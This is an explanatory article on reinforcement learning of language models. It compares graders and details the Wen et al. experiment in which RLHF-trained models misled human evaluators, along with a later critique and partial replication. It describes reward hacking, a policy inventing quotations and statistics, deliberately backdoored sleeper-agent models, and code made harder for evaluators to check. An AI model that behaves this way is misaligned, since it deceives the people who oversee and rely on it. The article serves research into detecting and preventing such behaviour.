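# Changing the grader while keeping the training prompts fixed in reinforcement learning of language models

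## What it means to change only the grader

Developers usually apply reinforcement learning to a language model after pre-training, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict text. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. A scoring procedure, called the grader, gives each answer a number, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The grader may be a person, a second language model, a statistical model of people's preferences, or a program that compares answers with a key.

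Language models trained with reinforcement learning sometimes agree with users who are wrong, argue well for false answers, or state more confidence than their accuracy warrants. The grader is an obvious possible cause, because it alone determines which answers training reinforces. The most direct way to test this is a grader swap, in which researchers train the same starting model on the same prompts with different graders, keeping everything else fixed, and compare the resulting policies.

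### One training step

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, offers a concrete case. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe steps of 32 questions each. The policy wrote 16 answers to every question, 512 in all, and a program scored them. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each answer with the other answers to the same question:

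A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here r_i is the reward of answer i and A_i is its advantage. The update changes the model's parameters to make the words of an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A cap on the size of each change keeps a single step from moving the policy too far. The run consisted of 10,400 of these steps.

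Because the advantage is relative, an answer that scores 0.8 gets a positive advantage only if the rest of the group averaged less. If all 16 answers receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces different algorithms to a common objective, the expected reward J = E[R], which depends on how probable the policy makes each output and how much reward that output earns. Changing the grader changes how outputs are rewarded. After the first update, the policies trained with the old and new graders differ, so the graders score different text from then on, and a small initial difference in scoring can compound.

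### Four kinds of grader

A rule-based verifier is a program that checks an answer against a reference or runs tests on it. For mathematics, it checks only the final result, which the policy must put in a set format such as a box. For code, it records which tests the code passes. The policy's reasoning doesn't affect the correctness score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, stresses that these checks take almost no compute and always give the same answer the same score. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses such verifiers as graders, usually with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

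Many qualities can't be checked this way. No one can write a formula for a helpful reply, so developers use data on people's preferences as a proxy, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would choose. Under the standard assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers one answer to another depends on the difference between the answers' underlying scores: P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of first − score of second))). Training a language model against this reward model is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model processes the prompt and the whole answer, including its tone and length, but is not normally given an answer key.

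Scoring with a reward model is fairly cheap, and much of the expense lies in the comparisons it learns from. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the price of a comparison at $0.67 from a human annotator and $0.06 from GPT-4. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), which studied hate-speech labelling without reinforcement learning, a human label cost $0.083 and a machine label about $0.001. The tasks are too different for the two sets of prices to show a trend, but the machine was far cheaper in both. Developers have responded by using models to make the comparisons. For example, the 66,000 preference pairs behind DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness reward model came from another DeepSeek model's judgments.

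An LLM judge is a language model that scores answers according to instructions. It can use the question, the full answer, a list of criteria and, if the developer supplies one, the correct solution. This flexibility requires computing power at every training step. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used four machines with eight graphics processors each to train the policy, and another four of the same size to run judges that reason before they score.

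A human grader can in principle consult anything, but only for as long as the budget allows. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of some 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and ten minutes to judge a computer program. They paid $3 for a correct judgment on the reading task and $1.50 for an incorrect one. These evaluators assessed finished models and did not grade during training, because that would have taken too long. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run produced about 5.3 million answers, and scoring them at three minutes each would take roughly 266,000 hours.

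All four kinds of grader can fail to measure what the developer wants. Wen and colleagues call the best available measure of the goal the oracle reward, written R*, and call the score that the policy learns from the training reward. A policy is reward hacking when it raises the training reward without improving what that reward was meant to measure. The distinction between the two rewards doesn't depend on the kind of grader, since a program can compute either one. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, R* required a solution to pass every test for a problem, 34 on average, while the training reward required it to pass only the two easiest.

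### How researchers measure the outcome

The human false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that human evaluators accept as correct. If it rises during training, wrong answers have become more convincing, whether or not the model intends this. Training also changes which questions the model gets wrong, so Wen and colleagues calculated the rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

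Sycophancy means fitting an answer to the user's view or wish at the expense of accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) measures it by averaging the probability that the policy endorses a false claim across prompts in which the user states or implies one. A model may also repeat a falsehood because it has not learned the correct answer, so evaluations commonly also ask the same question in a neutral form and compare the answers.

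Two further measures concern calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better on both. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence on ten answers and gets six right. Its ECE is 0.30 and its Brier score is 0.33. If it had given 60% on all ten, its ECE would be zero, but its Brier score would still be 0.24, because giving every answer the same confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by stating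 its true estimate of the probability.

### A rule for what a grader reinforces

A short piece of mathematics predicts which traits a grader will make more common. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the starting policy gives answer y, and r(y) the answer's reward. Suppose that training maximises expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, here with weight 1/b. The best possible policy is then

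p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(b · r(y)),

and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) contains a proof that no other policy does as well. Training tilts the starting policy towards high-reward answers, and b sets how steeply.

Now take any trait g that an answer either has (g = 1) or lacks (g = 0). Its frequency under the tilted policy is the sum of g(y)·p₀(y)·exp(b·r(y)) over all answers, divided by the same sum without g. Differentiating with respect to b gives

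d(frequency of g)/db = E[g·r] − E[g]·E[r] = Cov(g, r).

The covariance on the right is positive when answers with the trait receive more reward than average and negative when they receive less. At the start of training, it is taken under the starting policy, so researchers can estimate it before training by sampling answers and scoring them with each candidate grader. For larger b, Shapira and colleagues give the exact change as Cov(g, exp(b·r)) / E[exp(b·r)], with both terms taken under the starting policy. They base a theorem about sycophancy on this formula, letting g stand for agreement with a user's false belief.

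Suppose a policy gives each of four answers to a question with equal probability. A verifier scores the answers only on correctness. A persuadable judge gives some credit for correctness but also scores answers higher when their tone is confident.

| Answer | Verifier's score | Judge's score | Share at start | Share under verifier, b = 2 | Share under judge, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and hedged | 1 | 0.6 | 25% | 44% | 21% |
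| Correct and confident | 1 | 0.9 | 25% | 44% | 38% |
| Wrong and confident | 0 | 0.8 | 25% | 6% | 31% |
| Wrong and hedged | 0 | 0.2 | 25% | 6% | 9% |

If the trait is "wrong and confident", the mean reward under the verifier is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.25 × 0 − 0.25 × 0.5 = −0.125. Under the judge, the mean is 0.625 and the covariance is 0.25 × 0.8 − 0.25 × 0.625, or about +0.044. The sign of the covariance predicts whether the trait becomes more or less common. At b = 2, its share falls from 25% to about 6% with the verifier and rises to about 31% with the judge.

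Training with the judge raises accuracy from 50% to about 60%, but it also raises the confident share of wrong answers from a half to more than three quarters. A developer who tracked only accuracy would miss the second change. If confident errors fool people more easily than hedged ones, the human false positive rate rises too. Training with the verifier also reduces errors, but it leaves the confident share of the remaining ones at exactly one half, because the verifier's scores do not depend on tone.

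A shift can also reverse direction. With this judge, the share of wrong and confident answers peaks at about 33% near b = 4 and then declines, because correct and confident answers score higher still and eventually replace all the others. A grader that looks harmful after moderate training can therefore look harmless after much more. The effect also depends on the starting policy. If only 1% of its answers were wrong and confident, with the rest split equally among the other three types, the same judge at b = 2 would raise that share to about 1.4%.

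Real training differs from this ideal. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that several recent projects have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, and Liu and colleagues trained against their judges without one. The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas an update made for one prompt changes the model's behaviour on others. Finally, an answer that the policy never produces in training is never scored, even if it would have scored highly. The rule is best used to predict the direction of change in traits that the starting model already shows occasionally.

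### What a clean swap holds fixed

A clean swap changes the grader and keeps the prompts, the starting model, the algorithm and the amount of training the same. The comparison between DeepSeek-R1-Zero and DeepSeek-R1 does not meet this standard. DeepSeek-R1 reads better and scores far higher on benchmarks of user preference, and its training added reward models. But the improvement cannot be attributed to the grader, because DeepSeek also added example conversations, further supervised training and new prompts. Guo and colleagues used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final stage, because longer exposure risked reward hacking.

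Even when researchers hold all four conditions fixed, other things tend to change along with the grader. The most important is the information available to the grader. A verifier has the answer key and a reward model usually does not, so swapping one for the other changes both the type of grader and its access to the correct answer. The judge comparison by Liu and colleagues is unusually careful. It used about 117,000 shared prompts and the same training settings, and all the judges learned from the scores of one "gold-standard" model. But the judges that reason before scoring also learned from that model's written reasoning, which the other judges did not receive.

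Output format is another confounder. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was rewarded equally for correctness and for putting its reasoning between set tags, so its policy learned layout as well. Strict matching can do more damage. *TruthRL* (2025), a method that rewards models for answering truthfully or admitting ignorance, normally uses a language model to check answers. With a simple rule-based check instead, the policy declined to answer the vast majority of questions. Hallucinations fell from 19.4 to 3.6, but the overall truthfulness score fell from 37.2 to −3.6. The rule may have rejected correct answers in unexpected wording, which would have made declining safer than answering.

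Other swaps of this kind have changed very little. *SOAR* (2026), which introduces a training method for search agents, replaced an exact-match check with Claude Opus 4.8 under identical settings, and average performance rose from 0.4160 to 0.4187. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) helps explain why the two results differ. It compared rule-based and model-based verifiers and found that the choice matters most when the training data contain answers that are hard to check, and less when most answers are plain numbers.

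Reward scale is easier to overlook. A verifier typically returns 0 or 1, while the judges in the experiments of Liu and colleagues scored from 0 to 9. In the tilting formula, multiplying every reward by nine has the same effect as multiplying b by nine, so two runs with the same number of steps may apply very different pressure. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which removes the difference in units but also stretches a trivial gap between two judge scores to the same size as the gap between a right and a wrong answer.

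Chance also produces differences between runs, so a researcher who trains only once with each grader can easily mistake noise for an effect of the grader. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared one 8-billion-parameter model under three training conditions, one of which rewarded sycophancy. The main differences in calibration were not statistically significant.

Researchers who have looked at such comparisons lean towards four positions. Wen and colleagues argue that training a model on the approval of persuadable people makes it more persuasive but no more correct, though it is disputed how much of this comes from the evaluators' susceptibility and how much from their lack of facts and time. Others stress that correctness checks also have drawbacks, citing the poor readability of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but it is unclear whether rewarding correctness causes this problem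 or only fails to prevent it. More optimistic researchers expect stronger judges to solve the problem, but in Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policies that the gold-standard judge scored highest earned those scores with outputs that deceived it. Some hold that the starting model and the training set-up matter more than the grader. The formula of Shapira and colleagues confirms that the starting policy limits any shift, but it doesn't establish which influence is larger in practice.

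## The case that graders who can be persuaded teach models to mislead

People who judge an answer rarely check all of it. They look for familiar mistakes, skim the reasoning, and tend to accept answers that are assertive, long or in line with their own views. Training a model on these judgments therefore rewards some answers that are wrong but look right, which makes such answers more common. On this view, ordinary training predictably produces misleading models, even when everyone involved wants correct answers.

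The main evidence is the human study by Wen and colleagues, which appeared in September 2024 and at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They trained Llama-2-7B on a reading task and Deepseek-Coder-7B on a programming task. Both models are small and far weaker than current ones, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often current chatbots mislead people, though the mechanism might still apply to them.

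### From persuadable people to misleading models

In addition to the oracle reward and the training reward, the argument uses a human reward, which is the verdict of one person with limited time. Developers often use such verdicts to evaluate a finished model but train it on a cheaper automatic substitute, such as a reward model.

If rhetoric sways people, a reward model trained on their choices will give higher scores to rhetorical answers. The same rhetoric still sways people when they judge the trained model, so their approval rises along with the training reward, whether or not the answers have become more correct.

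The last step could fail because the policy trains only on the automatic score, and many ways of raising an automatic score are obvious to people. Wen and colleagues cite a summarisation model that raised its score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference text, by writing barely readable summaries that any reader would reject. A policy misleads people only if what it learned from the automatic grader also works on human evaluators who took no part in its training. The experiment tests for this transfer. If it occurs, human approval should rise more than correctness, and evaluators should make more mistakes, especially by accepting wrong answers.

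### Unintended and intended misleading

Earlier researchers had produced models that mislead, but they had deliberately steered the models to do so. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper agents*, fine-tuned a model to write subtly vulnerable code whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to subterfuge*, trained models on deliberately flawed reward signals. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models*, used natural prompts in their main experiments but told the model to deceive people in the part that involved human readers. These results leave open whether models would learn to mislead without such steering.

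Wen and colleagues call the behaviour in these experiments intended sophistry, and use unintended sophistry for misleading that emerges when the rewards, fine-tuning data and prompts are all innocuous. "Unintended" refers to the developer's aims, and whether the model intends anything is left open. The boundary is less sharp than the names imply. Wen and colleagues called intentionality a spectrum in a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a later critique of their experiment.

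Success at catching a deliberately corrupted model is weak evidence that a detector will catch misleading behavior that nobody planned. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activations to estimate whether the model's output is bad. An earlier probe had identified the flawed programs of one such corrupted model, the sleeper agent, with an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad output above a random good one, so guessing scores 50%. Wen and colleagues strengthened the method with a small neural network, tried many settings and reported the best result for each model. The probe still worked on the sleeper agent, but on their own trained model it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that the sleeper agent had learned to process triggered prompts differently, and a probe can detect that difference. A policy that writes bad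 programs after ordinary training may have no comparable internal signal.

### The tasks and the training rewards

The reading task uses QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct options. Wen and colleagues kept two of the four options for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The policy had to choose one and argue for it. In the programming task, the policy had to write a Python program to solve a problem from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems.

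The researchers first fine-tuned the reading model on 531 answers with arguments and the programming model on 2,148 reference programs. They then trained the models with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on 8,525 reading questions and 2,165 programming problems.

Two reward models graded the reading task, in separate runs. The task-specific model was trained on people's judgments of answers to QuALITY questions, where each answer came with an argument written by a human or GPT-4. The general model was trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users submit a prompt, see two models' replies and vote for the better one. Developers widely use Chatbot Arena to rank their models, so its votes are a good example of an innocuous training signal.

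The programming task had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average, and avoided complicated inputs. The training reward is based on this habit and uses only the two easiest tests, meaning those that the most programs from the starting model pass.

This rule, which checks only two easy cases, had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another. The oracle reward, which checks whether the code is right, predicted the verdicts less well, with a correlation of 0.49.

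### The people who judged the answers

The researchers hired 45 readers through the freelancing site Upwork and kept 35 after a training round. All were native English speakers, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or students. For programming, they hired 20 people and kept 10, all students of computer science or electronic engineering with Python experience. Some of the readers they dropped had agreed blindly with the model's arguments, so the remaining group should have been harder to mislead.

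The readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code on their own inputs, but the interface blocked copying so that they could not paste the program into ChatGPT. Evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice. They reported their confidence on a five-point scale from 0% to 100%, and Wen and colleagues counted anything above 50% as approval. Programmers earned $9 for a fully confident correct verdict and $1 for a fully confident wrong one.

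### What changed after training

Each set-up used 250 questions. Approval rose in all three, while correctness barely improved.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Human false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
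| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues report that with the Chatbot Arena reward model, correctness fell by 1.8 points while approval rose by 9.4. A developer who relied on human ratings would have seen a clear improvement. Checking a few examples by hand might not have corrected that impression, because the developer can be persuaded in the same way as the evaluators.

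The readers' error rate after task-specific training was 58.5%, even though they had the passage in front of them and a financial reason to get it right. Tossing a coin to accept or reject each answer would give an error rate of about 50%.

The sizes of these effects are less certain than their direction. In each set-up, the two models were both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers, on 200 of the 250 questions, so the false positive rates are based on roughly 100 questions or fewer. If each question counts as one independent judgment, the margin of error is about 13 points either side of each increase. The two reading runs started from the same model, but its measured false positive rate was 41.0% in one and 46.7% in the other, because the runs had separate verdicts and differed in which questions both models got wrong. The increases were almost identical, at 24.1 and 23.5 points, although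 one grader had learned from verdicts on this task and the other from general chat.

Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few unusually gullible ones do not explain the result. The share whose error rates rose was 71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the Chatbot Arena model and 90% in programming. Paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is the most fragile because it comes from only ten people.

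The evaluators did not become careless either. Readers used their full three minutes for both models. Programmers made more mistakes on the trained model's code even though they spent slightly longer on it, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests with more varied inputs.

Training the model also changed evaluators' confidence in their wrong judgments. Readers more often accepted a wrong answer with 100% confidence. Programmers mostly moved to 75%, perhaps because they knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program free of bugs. These figures should be read with caution because the payment scheme deliberately discouraged people from choosing 50%.

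### How wrong answers became more convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after training, but its inventions became more convincing. One question asked what would follow from redirecting funds towards open-access journals. Both versions wrongly chose the answer that publishers' funds would increase. The starting version offered a loose general argument about publishing costs. The trained version presented what looked like quotations from the passage, with named economists and estimated gains of $1.7 billion a year for the United Kingdom and $16 billion for the United States. An evaluator cited these statistics as the reason for accepting the answer.

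The trained model sometimes used real passages selectively. It also argued more consistently than the starting model. In one case, the starting model began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which an evaluator noticed at once, while the trained model defended the wrong option throughout. Its errors in cause and effect were also subtler. These traits are virtues in an argument for a correct answer, but in an argument for a wrong one they remove the signs that would have alerted a reader.

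In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator usually wrote, while the starting model's typically failed the first. One problem involved winter tyres that wear out after a set number of days. The trained model counted the freezing days, divided by the life of a set of tyres and rounded up. This program passed three of the evaluator's tests but only 44.7% of the full set. The starting model's program did not do much worse on the full set, at 34.2%, but it failed the evaluator's first test.

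The two measures can move in opposite directions. In a problem about rearranging numbers so that they sum to zero, the starting model put its logic in a short, separate function, where an evaluator could easily find the mistake. The trained model used nested loops with no separate function, so the evaluator resorted to running tests, which the program passed. Yet the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full tests, compared with 58.3% for the starting model's.

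Wen and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured code structure. The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through a program. They also contained fewer of the errors that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

The grader cannot have rewarded obscure code directly, because passing two tests earns the same reward however readable the program is. Obscurity may have spread because it happened to occur in programs that passed, or because nothing discouraged it. Both explanations would apply to any grader that ignores readability, even one that checks correctness perfectly.

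### Training on the oracle reward

So far, the comparison is between a model before and after training, so the increase in false positives could in principle come from reinforcement learning itself, regardless of the grader. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained on the same tasks with the oracle reward. The reading model was rewarded only for choosing the correct option, and the programming model only for passing every test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

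Correctness rose this time. Human approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than it had with the original training rewards. The rise in correctness also shows that the training code could improve the models. If it couldn't, the lack of progress in the main runs would not be evidence about their graders.

An example shows why the choice of tests matters. Suppose 30% of a starting model's programs are correct, 20% are wrong but pass the two easiest tests, and 50% fail at least one of those tests. With b = 2, the tilting formula gives the following shares.

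| Program | Reward for two easiest tests | Reward for all tests | Share at start | Share after training on two tests | Share after training on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 30% | 53% | 76% |
| Wrong, passes both easy tests | 1 | 0 | 20% | 35% | 7% |
| Wrong, fails an easy test | 0 | 0 | 50% | 12% | 17% |

At the start, about 29% of the wrong programs pass both easy tests. Training on those two tests raises the share to 75%, and an evaluator who tries two or three simple inputs will accept many of these wrong programs. Training on all the tests leaves the share at 29%, because every wrong program earns the same reward of zero. The formula therefore accounts for the more convincing errors, but it does not match the experiment on correctness. Correct programs pass the easy tests too, so the formula predicts a substantial rise in correctness under either grader, but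 in the experiment correctness barely rose with the two-test reward.

On the reading task, the oracle reward depended only on the chosen option, so it did not train the model to argue well. The model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often marked themselves unsure, which counted as withholding approval. This kept the false positive rate low but did not make evaluators better at recognising right answers. The programming results were more encouraging, as evaluators became more confident and better calibrated, so their confidence was a better guide to whether a program worked.

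Swapping the grader in the reading task also changed several things at once. The reward models had learned from people, had no answer key, and scored the argument along with the choice, while the oracle reward came from an answer key and ignored the argument. Any of these differences could have made the model less misleading. The experiment did not include a grader that had the key but still scored arguments for persuasiveness, which would have helped to separate the effects of these differences.

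### What the graders had in common with the evaluators

The experiment's time limits applied only to the people who evaluated the finished models, so it does not show that hurried graders teach models to mislead. The people whose verdicts trained the task-specific reward model were told to do their best, with no time limit. Chatbot Arena did not limit its voters' time either, although Wen and colleagues note that crowdsourced voters often spend only a minute or so.

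The lack of a time limit in training strengthens the case in one respect, because unhurried judgments still produced a grader that rewarded convincing errors. But it also weakens the case, because the experiment cannot show how much of the effect would disappear if the evaluators had an hour or knew the passage well. The researchers acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' ability. They also asked only for a verdict of right or wrong, and evaluators who gave more detailed feedback might have been harder to fool.

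In the programming experiment, both training rewards came from automatic tests, were computed in the same way and returned 1 or 0. They differed only in how many of the tests they ran, not in whether a human or a machine did the grading, which makes programming the cleaner of the two swaps. The result also broadens the claim, because it means a grader that is neither a person nor a model of one can teach a policy to mislead people if it misses the same errors they do. A developer who replaces human ratings with a small set of tests may therefore still train a model to mislead, and adding tests that people would not think to run directly addresses this problem.

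Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that major bugs in the experimental set-up may account for much of the reported effect.

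## Whether misleading persists when the grader has the facts

Chandna and colleagues report bugs that limited the text available during training. In the reading task, the code cut each story from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482 before passing it to the policy. The reward models scored arguments without receiving the story, so they could not tell a real quotation from an invented one. If these bugs explain the results, the experiment shows what happens when neither the policy nor its grader has the facts, and a better-informed grader might prevent the problem.

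Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people. They say this has already happened in production systems that learned from their users' feedback. But they doubt that the experiment shows much about ordinary training on annotators' judgments, which it was meant to represent.

### How the missing text came to light

Chandna and colleagues planned to extend the experiment and began by rerunning the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. As they expected, training reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. But each trained policy gave a single letter, either A or B, on about 98% of questions. The starting checkpoint published with the original code already answered "B" 88.5% of the time, which the original researchers had not known. A model that used the stories would not behave like this, so Chandna and colleagues went through the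 code and found the cut.

The stories had to be shortened somewhat because Llama 2 can process only 4,096 tokens at once, but the limit in the code was about 8.5 times smaller. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened stories and asked whether the shortened one still contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that it did not for 86–88% of questions.

A policy that answered the remaining 12% or so correctly and guessed on the rest would score about 56%. The original model scored about 52% before training and 50% after, so it had little room to improve. This ceiling is approximate, since the opening of a story or the wording of the options may hint at the answer. Even so, accuracy on the reading task probably stayed flat more because of the missing text than because of any tendency in the reward models to score rhetoric highly.

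Suppose a grader without the story scores the four answers from the earlier example, giving 0.8 to both confident answers and 0.2 to both hedged ones, whether or not they are correct. These scores have no covariance with correctness, so under the tilting formula accuracy stays at 50%. At b = 2, the share of wrong answers that are confident rises from 50% to about 77%. Similarly, accuracy in the reading task stayed flat while the errors became more convincing.

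The programming task had milder problems. The code cut problem descriptions at 384 tokens, removing the end of about 30% of them, and limited the policy's programs to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this second limit may have favoured dense code, because a program cut off at the limit fails its tests. That would help explain why the trained model's wrong programs had so few helper functions. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if these limits accounted for most of the programming result.

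### What the original paper disclosed

Chandna and colleagues say that Wen and colleagues' paper mentions neither the cut stories nor the reward models' missing context. They are right about the cuts but a little unfair about the reward models, because an appendix to the paper lists the inputs for every stage of training. According to that list, the task-specific reward model receives the question, the answer options, and the chosen answer with its argument, but not the passage.

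However, the same table also omits the passage from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received a fragment of it. Readers could easily have assumed that the table left out the passage because it was an obvious input, especially as the main text describes a task about long passages. The table lists the programming policy's input only as "problem" and does not show that the code shortened many of the problems.

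The original authors say that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose. The task-specific reward model was trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues (2024), *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, whose judges did not have the full passage either. In their reply to the critique, the original authors add that people with limited time cannot check a long passage for every answer, so a reward model without the passage simulates realistic, weak supervision. They defend the cuts as common in popular training software. Leading laboratories may have the computing power to avoid them, but many other companies may not.

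The earlier judges had help that the reward model lacked, which weakens the comparison between them. Khan and colleagues gave their judges a tool that marked which quotations really came from the story, and in some conditions the judges read a debate between two models. The evaluators in the final human study were also better informed than the reward model, because they had three minutes with the passage. Even in a hurry, they could look up a suspicious quotation, which a grader without the passage cannot do. The argument is stronger for the Chatbot Arena reward model, since people who vote on chat replies often have no source document to check.

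The reply also does little to justify withholding most of the story from the policy. A developer may have to accept a grader that cannot check everything, but would rarely train a model to answer questions about a text it has barely seen. Wen and colleagues call their set-up "a standard RLHF pipeline", which is hard to defend for the reading task.

The human data remain valid. Arguments the policy learned from a grader that didn't have the passage also persuaded people who could consult it. This transfer is more surprising than the original paper suggested.

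### The partial replication

Chandna and colleagues then corrected the set-up of the reading task and trained again with a general reward model. They replaced Llama-2-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which can process 128,000 tokens, and gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also asked the policy to reason before choosing an answer. In the original prompts the answer came first, so the explanation could only justify a choice the policy had already made.

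The corrected grader had the story, but its new prompts also added a description of an external check that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, as in the debate experiment. They instruct the reward model not to trust unverified quotations.

| Run | Model and prompts | Text available | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Llama 2, answer first | Policy: 482 tokens; reward model: no story | About 52% → 50% |
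| Story removed again | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Policy: shortened story; reward model: no story | Stays near chance |
| Fully corrected | Llama 3.1, reasoning first | Full story for both | 49% → 72% |

In the fully corrected run, the training reward and accuracy rose together. Part of the early improvement came from learning the format, because some early responses ran out of space before reaching an answer. But guessing gives about 50% accuracy, so formatting alone cannot explain an accuracy of 72%. The policy also went from favouring one letter to using A and B fairly evenly.

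The run with the story removed again separates the effect of the text from that of the new model and prompts. Accuracy fell back to around chance, which shows how much the text contributed, but reward hacking did not return. The missing text was therefore not enough to produce reward hacking in Llama 3.1 with the new prompts, so the older model or the older prompts must have played some part in the original reward hacking. This contradicts Chandna and colleagues, who attribute it entirely to the missing text. If the quotation check stayed on, it may have protected the reward model from invented evidence even without the story.

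Whether a run counts as reward hacking also depends on the definition. Chandna and colleagues count it only if the training reward rises while accuracy falls. Under the broader definition, accuracy only has to stay flat or fall, and the run without the story appears to fit. The original claim about people did not require accuracy to fall either, and a policy whose accuracy stayed near chance could still have become more persuasive.

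No human evaluators judged the corrected model's answers, so its human false positive rate is unknown. A model that is right 72% of the time makes fewer errors than before, but the remaining ones could be more convincing. A reward model that scores arguments might still reward polish in wrong answers it fails to catch. The replication covers one of the three original set-ups, and Chandna and colleagues did not test the new model and the new prompts separately. They also had to retune the learning rate and the KL penalty.

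Each run took about three days on eight graphics processors, and the academic budget allowed only one run at a time. Chandna and colleagues call their experimental evidence partial and argue that the bugs alone are enough to threaten the original conclusions. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the human study with the full stories.

### What the audit implies for the oracle reward

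Wen and colleagues list only one set of reinforcement learning inputs for each task, so the runs with the oracle reward probably used the same shortened prompts. If so, the reading policy saw equally little of the story in both arms. Since false positives rose less with the oracle reward, this suggests that a policy that lacks the facts does not become nearly as misleading when its grader has the correct answers and ignores the argument.

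Correctness rose with the oracle reward, but most of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The policy must therefore have improved on the few answerable questions or learned to use hints in the text and options. It cannot have become much better at understanding the full stories.

The audit also shows that the two graders in the reading task differed more than it had seemed. The reward models lacked the passage as well as the answer key, so the comparison is between a grader with complete information about which answers are correct and one with almost none.

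| | Grader lacks the facts | Grader has the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Policy has a shortened story | Original reward-model runs: accuracy flat, false positives up about 24 points | Oracle-reward run: accuracy up, much smaller rise in false positives |
| Policy has the full story | No run | Replication: accuracy up 23 points, no human evaluation |

The replication's reward model had access to the story when it scored the argument, unlike any grader in the original experiment. This reward model's effect on accuracy was encouraging, but the most important measure of persuasive misleading is missing.

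The programming comparison is less affected. Both of its graders ran real tests on programs written from the same shortened problem descriptions under the same length limit. These flaws could have made all the trained policies write worse or more obscure code, but they do not readily explain why training on two easy tests misled evaluators more than training on the full set. This comparison is now the stronger evidence that the grader matters, although only ten people judged the programs.

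The empty cell in the table is the case most relevant to capable models, which may know much more about their own work than the people grading it do. A theoretical paper and a set of shopping experiments address this case.

### A policy that knows more than its evaluator

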